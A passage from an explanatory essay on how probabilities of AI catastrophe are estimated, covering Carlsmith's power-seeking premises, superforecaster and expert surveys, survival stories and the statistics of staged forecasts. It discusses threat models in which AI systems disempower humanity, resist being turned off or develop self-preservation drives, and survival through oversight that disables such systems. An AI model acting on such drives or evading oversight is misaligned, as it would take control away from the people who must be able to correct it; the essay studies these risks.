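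Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a related complaint. He thought that Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask whether a particular AI system would cause a disaster, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system. Suppose that 20 developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 95% chance of avoiding it. A reader who pictures only one developer will start from 95%, but the chance that all 20 avoid it is only 36% if the developers are independent. They probably aren't independent, because they use similar methods and may face the same laws, so the chance should be higher.

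Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task because it would include human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have said more about the need for a state in which no one deploys dangerous systems.

### Are the reviewers' answers linked?

The 2023 LessWrong post that attributed underestimates to shared rules of thumb used these reviews as an example. Its author calculated the correlations between the reviewers' log odds for different premises, and most were positive. For instance, reviewers who thought safe systems would be much harder to build also tended to think that serious damage would lead to disempowerment. The post suggested that both answers might come from a general belief that change happens in sudden jumps.

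This is very weak evidence, as the author said. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the 15 pairs of premises reuse the same answers, so they aren't 15 separate tests. The author also had to leave out one reviewer and spread Soares's three figures over six premises. If we use only the nine reviewers in the table, ten of the 15 correlations are positive. Removing Thorstad changes the sign of four correlations and leaves 12 positive. The third and fifth premises remain correlated, at 0.93 with Thorstad and 0.79 without him.

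Reviewers' answers can be correlated across premises even if every reviewer conditions properly, because a pessimist and an optimist can both do so and still disagree about every premise. The correlations matter more to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe and wants to combine their answers. That reader can combine the nine figures for each premise and then multiply the results, or multiply each reviewer's figures and then combine the nine products.

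| | Combine each premise, then multiply | Multiply for each reviewer, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Using averages | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Using medians | 9.6% | 3.5% |

Averaging the reviewers' answers to each premise before multiplying halves the estimate, because this removes the effect of Kokotajlo and Lifland each giving high answers to nearly every premise. Their two products make up almost three-quarters of the 11.2%. The 11.2% is the right estimate for a reader who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right, for the same reason that it was correct to multiply separately for strong and ordinary candidates before averaging.

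With medians, the difference is reversed. Several reviewers gave one premise an unusually low figure, such as the anonymous reviewer's 10%, which lowered their whole product. Most of these low answers have little effect on the median for each premise.

### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to assess the same premises. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

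| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was lower than Carlsmith's, even though they thought it twice as likely that the first three premises would all be true (42% against 21%). Their estimate was lower because they thought it about 21 times less likely that the resulting systems would cause serious damage and then disempower humanity.

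The remaining difference is about the sixth premise, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. Someone could agree with the superforecasters about what will happen and still be certain that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. With the superforecasters' medians for the first five premises, that person would estimate the risk at 0.5%, compared with 0.2% if they also accepted the median of 40% for the sixth.

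The superforecasters' overall median was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for each stage. They may have noticed that multiplying stages gave too low an answer and adjusted for it. Good Judgment had asked them about this directly, naming the fallacy and asking whether their product differed from the probability they would have given without stages. But the gap isn't good evidence of an adjustment by itself, because multiplying medians can mislead in either direction. With Carlsmith's nine reviewers, it gave almost three times the median of the individual products.

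The answers to some extra questions are hard to compare with the 1%. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, and a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 if it does. This implies a 2.4% chance of both. The later deadline could explain why this is higher than 1%, but the questions also define the AI systems differently. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be possible by 2070 as that AGI would arrive by then.

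Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on such long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also expected thoughtful people to give lower estimates than his. But he accepted that good forecasters may be better at weighing arguments than at explaining how they weighed them.

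### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reversed the usual procedure in their paper on AI survival stories. They asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and proposed four stories:

- In a *technical plateau*, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a *cultural plateau*, humanity stops it, for example by banning the research.
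- In *alignment*, extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- In *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If these are the only ways to survive, catastrophe happens exactly when all four fail. By the chain rule, its probability is the product of each one's chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed. The probability of catastrophe would be about 6% if each of these chances were 50%, and about 66% if each were 90%.

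The philosopher Leonard Dung welcomed the method because it makes optimists defend their view too, instead of treating survival as the default. But he pointed out that a forecaster who overlooks a survival story will overestimate the risk. His example is a world with many extremely powerful AI systems, most of which have goals people didn't intend. None can take over because the others would stop it, and humans may have no control over any of them. Cappelen and colleagues count such worlds as oversight, but Dung thinks they fit the definition of oversight badly.

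Adding a fifth story called "any other way of surviving" makes the list complete but doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Similarly, the figure for "oversight" will be wrong if the forecaster overlooked a scenario that falls under it by definition.

Dung concluded that survival stories give an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. The usual method, listing the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, gives a lower bound because forecasters may miss some. He recommended using both methods. If a forecaster's lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

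This works for missing stories but not for the other errors. Both methods multiply probabilities to get the probability of catastrophe, so a reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the result in both. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from Carlsmith's six premises or more than 66% from the four survival stories, so they couldn't reach Soares's 77% with either method, whatever the evidence.

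The supposed upper bound can therefore be lower than the true probability. Suppose there are five ways to survive, and each has a 90% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. The true chance of catastrophe is then 59%. A forecaster who overlooks one of the five but judges the others correctly gets 66%, which is too high, as Dung expects. But if the forecaster is also reluctant to give high figures and says 80% instead of 90% for each of the four, the result is 41%, because the lower figures reduce the estimate by more than the omission raises it.

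Failing to condition each stage's probability on the earlier failures is also likely to make the estimate too low. Governments too divided to ban dangerous research may also be too divided to oversee it, so a cultural plateau and oversight are likely to fail together. A reluctance to give high probabilities would push the estimate up only if the forecaster followed Soares's suggestion and listed the things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

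### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk himself. He considered five things that could prevent a catastrophe, a method close to the survival stories.

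| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance it does | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| If not, better alignment methods do | 70% | 30% |
| If not, a near miss makes people shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| If not, the AI still can't kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

The figures in the last column multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog thought this alarmingly high, and put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as human misuse, at about 8%. Harms criticised the 2.6% estimate with his example of a century of small risks. Bentham's Bulldog said that he had conditioned each figure on the earlier ones, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities that an argument depends on.

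In his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms argued that conditioning had failed in practice. The third-stage estimate, for example, should assume that ordinary training has not made AI safe. But the blogger's reasons for optimism at that stage included steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding behaviour that people want) and training it in many different environments, both of which he had already relied on at the second stage. If they failed there, they can't be reasons to expect success at the third.

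Harms asked why these were separate stages. Two 70% chances of success combine to a 91% chance that some form of alignment will work. That sounds like a strong claim that needs a strong argument, even though each 70% sounds modest.

To see how much this could matter, suppose there is a 25% chance that controlling superintelligent AI is a hard problem. If it is hard, ordinary training has a 75% chance of failing, better methods also have a 75% chance of failing, and the chance that no near miss leads to a shutdown is 85%. If it is not hard, these chances are 15%, 15% and 25%. Averaged over the two possibilities, they match the blogger's own 30%, 30% and 40%, but each failure is now evidence that the problem is hard.

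| | Bentham's Bulldog | With the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent agents get built | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails | 30% | 30% |
| Better methods fail too | 30% | 53% |
| No near miss leads to a shutdown | 40% | 79% |
| The AI can kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Total | 2.6% | 8.9% |

The 8.9% is not a corrected version of the 2.6%, because the strength of the shared factor is made up. If the blogger's 30% for better methods is conditional on ordinary training failing, it already includes whatever he would learn from that failure. But then he thinks better methods are no more likely to fail than ordinary training was, even though they will be needed only if the problem has turned out to be harder than he expected. He could defend that by arguing that researchers will have far better tools by then, or AI systems to help them. Some links between stages could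 also make catastrophe less likely. For example, if the failure of ordinary training is obvious, people may be more willing to shut the AI down.

Harms disputed the 60% chance of a shutdown by splitting it into five steps. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, he said, the chance of all five is about one in three. He was using the method he was criticising, and his steps are linked too. An event frightening enough to unite governments would hardly go unnoticed, and governments that had just won such a struggle would have a strong reason to keep the ban.

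His list of missing routes is more convincing. Even if most superintelligent systems were safe, a single rogue one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon. People might also lose power gradually as they gave up more and more to compete with AI. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that, for catastrophes in general, blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from one pathway, but people should check other routes and shared vulnerabilities before drawing conclusions about the overall risk.

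Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a frightening incident, and if they do build it, things might turn out fine. The blogger's figures imply a 97% chance that things would turn out fine if it were built, considering only the risk from AI with bad goals. Harms thinks that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom if superintelligence is built is either overconfident or uninformed. The two-stage version makes the blogger's confidence easier to see, but it doesn't show who is right.

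By Dung's reasoning, the blogger's 2.6% should be an upper bound, since he may have missed a way to survive, and Carlsmith's 5% should be a lower bound. These bounds conflict, even though Carlsmith's figure covers only the years to 2070 and the blogger set no deadline. But Dung's test works only when one person uses both methods. The two men disagree about the probabilities, so the conflict doesn't show that either made the kind of error Dung had in mind.

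### Ten steps to transformative AI

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used stages to estimate when advanced AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, where "transformative AGI" roughly means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Each of their ten probabilities was conditional on success at the earlier steps.

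| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
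| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The commenter who calculated that a six-stage forecaster has only an 8% chance of avoiding a serious underestimate was criticising this forecast. His calculation had problems, but the forecast's later probabilities may still not be fully conditioned on the earlier steps. By the third step, the world has AI that can learn any job faster than a person can. Such AI could help design cheaper chips and better robots, and investors would have an enormous incentive to pay for factories and power stations. If the figures for cost, robots and production don't fully account for this, they are too low.

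Correcting them would not necessarily make transformative AGI likely. If we raise those three figures to 50%, 80% and 70%, the combined probability rises only to 2.5%. The ten figures would have to average about 93% for it to reach 50%. Someone who expects transformative AGI by 2043 therefore has to reject most of the figures, or argue that a single development would make nearly all the steps succeed together.

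By late 2026, none of the five possible derailments had stopped AI development. If the risk of derailment is spread evenly over the years to 2043, getting through the first few years without one raises the total only from 0.4% to about 0.5%. Technical progress matters more. AI models have improved quickly since 2023, and the first two steps now look more likely. If both were certain, the original figures for the other steps would give a total of 1.7%.

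We can ask the same question about that 1.7% as about Silver's figures for Trump once he had got through four stages. Would Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, or anyone else, still think transformative AGI so unlikely by 2043 if AI could already learn any job faster than people? The answer depends heavily on the cost step, because the total can't be higher than the 16% given to that step. The step concerns the cost of systems able to do almost any job, so falling prices for today's models don't settle it.

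Even a correct estimate of 0.4% would be weak evidence about the danger from AI. The systems in Carlsmith's first premise have to be very good at planning and at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion, but they don't have to be cheap, control robots or do most human jobs. AI could meet those requirements long before it could do a plumber's work for $25 an hour.

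## What surveys and tournaments on AI risk show

Most of the staged estimates came from one or two people each. Surveys collect answers from hundreds or thousands of people and usually report the median, which a few extreme answers can't change much. But a large sample doesn't remove an error that most respondents share, and people who study AI may well have learned the subject from the same teachers, papers and colleagues.

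### The choice of people and questions

AI Impacts ran surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results for 2023, when 2,778 people took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, that was about 15% of the researchers it contacted, all of whom had published at one of six leading venues. Different respondents got different versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% on every version but one, where it was 10%. (The results of the 2024 survey had still not come out in October 2025.)

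AI Impacts reported that the expected time until AI matches human performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys were fourteen months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Researchers were right to respond to what they saw, but many were probably responding to the same few events, so their agreement on an earlier date is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be.

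People who already fear AI may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts left risk out of its invitation and also checked the answers of respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. These respondents had barely considered the subject, so the literature on AI risk can't have influenced them much directly and probably isn't the source of the 5%.

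However, these respondents may also have shared a habit of picking a small round number when they had no firm view, and 5% is a natural choice when the question asks for a percentage. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was also 5%. When the researchers asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to roughly 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) cites this result as a warning about the wording of expert surveys. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts, who have usually thought about probabilities before. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still lower the median by a factor of 750.

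The choice of respondents can also greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. Among the AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap is probably due to who chooses to attend such an event. Panels of experts can have a milder form of this selection problem if the organisers recruit them through groups that work on AI risk.

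### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts about these dangers and many shorter-term questions, explained their reasoning, and tried to change each other's minds. They could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

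The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, from any cause. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

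About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and they tend to read the same authors. Dropouts could have changed the sample further, since 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. We can't tell from the medians how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from the experts' ties to this community.

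Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, although the technical questions have little in common. Even on nuclear war, where the groups were closest in percentage points, a commenter noted that the specialists' median for extinction was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. This sevenfold difference is slightly larger in proportion than their difference on extinction from all causes. Both groups may have been applying a general belief about how easily civilisation breaks down. If so, an expert's worry about pandemics is weak evidence on whether to trust the same expert's worry about AI.

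### Four months of argument

After four months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

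The first finding has another explanation. If two people agree about the next few years but disagree about whether anyone can control very advanced AI, their forecasts will differ only in the long run, even if both reason carefully. The second finding is better evidence of a problem, because people who overestimate how many others agree with them have probably been talking mostly to people who do.

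Participants who commented on the announcement had more mundane explanations for the stalemate. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and finding other people's notes hasty. He said feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the details. Another said that a conversation in a comment thread had never changed his mind, and he wished he could have set up calls. Since some participants hardly had a conversation, the stalemate doesn't prove that the two sides had heard and rejected each other's best arguments. In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, with a smaller group.

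### The first check on accuracy

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rule of predicting no change.

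Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That couldn't have happened if everyone had made the same mistakes, so the errors across all 38 questions must have been partly independent. On AI, however, both groups erred in the same direction. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress AI systems actually made.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
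|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are not independent evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. If they were independent, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 on the experts', a likelihood ratio of 65 in favour of the experts' view. If the Olympiad result, the least likely of the four, would only have happened if the other three had too, the probabilities are 2.3% and 8.6%, and the ratio is less than 4. The right ratio is somewhere between these two, and probably much closer to 4.

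Both groups overestimated progress on some other technologies, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So a general tendency to underrate new technology can't explain the errors on AI.

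Accuracy on the short-term questions has not so far settled the dispute about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The forecasters most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to 45 of the shorter-term questions, so those answers could reveal little about which group was more accurate. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

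### Two camps or one scale?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences. He asked 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. About 10% of the people he emailed replied.

He concluded that the experts form two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a "controllable tool" and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the other see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

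If this is right, a survey of 111 experts may hold far fewer than 111 separate views, and its median may depend on which camp turned up. Suppose that 60 respondents give a 2% chance of catastrophe and 51 give 30%. The median is 2%. If the organisers had happened to reach five more people from the second camp and five fewer from the first, the median would have been 30%. A response rate of 10% leaves plenty of room for an accident like that. (The numbers are invented, because Field asked for agreement with statements and not for probabilities.)

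But Field's evidence for two camps is thin. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Such correlations would also appear if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to worried. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either camp. For instance, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

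Because one expert's answers are correlated, they shouldn't count as separate reasons for or against worrying. If five answers had an average correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 2.3 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of sources.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. For example, 41% of experts unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with the concept. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

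It could equally be that people who already worry about AI read more about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Field also attended, so they had probably read much of the same material. The group was also very small. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. When Field gave participants one of four short texts, including an excerpt on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, their views hardly changed. A few pages can't make up for years of not knowing a field, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics doubt the risk because they know little about it.

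### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed the same people regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of leading computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

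The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. The differences were small and rarely significant, even between people who build AI and economists, who might be expected to be more sceptical of it. Either professional training matters less than people think, or the professions now get their picture of AI from the same places, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. On questions where experts gave a range as well as a best guess, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

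Suppose two experts forecast AI's share of electricity use, with best guesses of 5% and 9%, and each gives a distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average variance within the experts' forecasts is 2², or 4. The best guesses are each 2 points from their average of 7%, so the variance between experts is also 4.

Now suppose that both experts relied on a report that overstated the figure by 3 points. Without it they would have said 2% and 6%, and the variances would still have been 4 and 4. An error that everyone shares moves all the forecasts together, so it doesn't show up in either part of the variation. The 51% therefore shows that the panel's members disagree, but it can't rule out a mistaken assumption common to all of them, which can be detected only by comparing the forecasts with what happens.

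### A question about the panel itself

The institute wants questions it can score, and this led to an error in its first report. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description.

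The two answers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the panel's vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another critic raised the problem. It defended asking about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about how rapid progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes. It also said that its main findings didn't depend on this question, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report could stand. But at least one superforecaster admitted he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so it's unclear what the 23% measures. Experts answering it also have to guess what their colleagues will think, which makes their answers even less independent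 than usual.

A similar issue affects the panel's forecasts for AGI, which come from a survey in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast whether and when a majority of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

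### The median of products and the product of medians

The median expert's own estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 might be quite different from the 40% we get by multiplying the experts' medians of 80% and 50%. An example with three invented experts shows why.

| | First stage | Second stage, given the first | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Expert B | 90% | 40% | 36% |
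| Expert C | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 36% |

The median of the three products is 36%, but the product of the two stage medians is only 16%. If Expert C had said 90% for both stages, both stage medians would have been 90% and their product 81%, but the median of the three products would still have been 36%.

The two methods agree when the experts' estimates fall in the same order at every stage, because the same person then gives the median each time. This would happen if experts differed only in how optimistic they were overall. A gap between the two figures, like the one among Carlsmith's reviewers, is therefore a sign that experts disagree about more than that. Researchers should ask each respondent for a probability at every stage, multiply each person's answers together, and then combine the results. A published table of medians for each stage doesn't contain enough information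 to do this.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

If experts share an assumption that AI will improve slowly, they should repeatedly underestimate its progress. Forecasts about mathematics are one way to test this. In August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions about AI in science, including one about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems of which people had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. A quarter of experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

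Little more than a year later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it was valid the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which surely counts as substantial help.

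A 60% forecast for something that then happens is reasonable, but the timing it implies is harder to defend. If an expert thought success equally likely in each remaining year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would mean only about a 7% chance by late November 2026. Even an 81% chance by 2040 would mean only about 12%. Most of the experts probably expected AI to improve over time, which would make success in the early years even less likely.

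The panel's other forecasts show a similar pattern. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a test of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so luck may have played a part. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The experts' median for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before that survey closed, a new model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours.

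Earlier forecasters had the same trouble. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews forecasts that its author had commissioned for the MATH and MMLU tests. First-year progress was far above what most forecasters thought likely. The author and the experts consulted had underestimated it too.

Some groups have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on two tests, one of AI research engineering and one of advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two more. On a fifth test, of cybersecurity skills, it was 20 percentage points too low, so the one large error was again an underestimate. Forecasting a year ahead is easier than forecasting to 2030 or 2040, because a wrong belief about the speed of progress leads to a smaller error over a shorter period.

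Nearly all of these errors occurred because language models improved faster than most people expected. They are therefore not independent evidence of a shared assumption, for the same reason that the tournament's four AI results were not four separate wins for the experts. A group with no bias could misjudge the speed of that improvement through bad luck, and would then appear to be wrong repeatedly.

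Repeated surveys help to separate bad luck from bias. Forecasters who were merely unlucky should correct themselves fully after a surprise, and their later errors should go in both directions. The panel has revised its views somewhat. Its members rated AI's expected importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology comparable to electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average among those who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Yet even after the surprises of 2025, the panel made forecasts in spring 2026 that a new model nearly overtook within weeks. This looks more like persistent bias than bad luck, although the evidence covers little more than a year. If the bias is real, the median date of 2050 for AGI is probably too late.

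Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, which is a reason to raise the same experts' estimate of the chance of extinction. But the panel's record doesn't show that this estimate is too low, because it concerns what AI can do. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises disagreed with him mainly about how much harm AI would do, and none of the forecasts scored so far tests that question.

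## Finding the premise on which a disagreement turns

Surveys can measure how far people disagree about the harm AI will do, but they rarely show which premise causes the disagreement. Several methods try to find that premise by looking for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main issue. In one test, worried experts and sceptical forecasters spent eight weeks looking for cruxes about AI risk. By their own estimates, answering the best one they found would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

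### Listing the premises

The simplest method needs only pencil and paper. Suppose a town plans a tram line, and somebody gives five arguments that hardly anyone will use it:

1. In a survey, few residents said they would ride it.
2. Buses already cover the same route cheaply.
3. A similar line in the next town runs almost empty.
4. Shoppers will drive, because parking in the centre is free.
5. The route misses the hospital and the university, where many people work.

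The table marks the premises that each argument needs, and the last column counts the arguments that survive if a premise is false.

| Premise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Arguments left if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket will cost £4 | × | × | × | × | | 1 |
| The town won't grow much | × | | × | | | 3 |
| The survey reached typical residents | × | | | | | 4 |
| Bus fares will stay low | | × | | | | 4 |
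| Parking will stay free | | | | × | | 4 |
| The council won't change the route | | | | | × | 4 |

None of the five arguments includes the price of a ticket, but they depend on it. People in the survey were asked about £4 tickets, the next town charges £4, and few people would choose a cheap bus or free parking over a tram that cost £1.

Suppose each argument has a likelihood ratio of 2 if its premises are true and 1 otherwise, and that the arguments are independent once we know which premises are true. Starting from even odds, all five arguments together justify 97% confidence that the tram will be nearly empty. If tickets are cheap, only the fifth argument still counts, and confidence should fall to 67%. A forecaster who has heard all the arguments, is 70% sure of the £4 ticket and accepts the other premises should be 88% confident. Learning that parking won't stay free would lower the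 97% only to 94%, so the forecaster should ask about the ticket price first.

An argument can still have some weight when its premise is false, as the forged spreadsheet showed. For each cross in the table, it helps to note how much weight the argument would have if the premise were false.

The table can't reveal a premise that nobody has written down. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Checking each argument for one kind at a time may reveal missing premises. Sorting them this way also separates the premises that evidence could settle from those it couldn't. For example, Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed partly about whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which no forecast can settle.

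### Double crux, hypothesis maps and conditional trees

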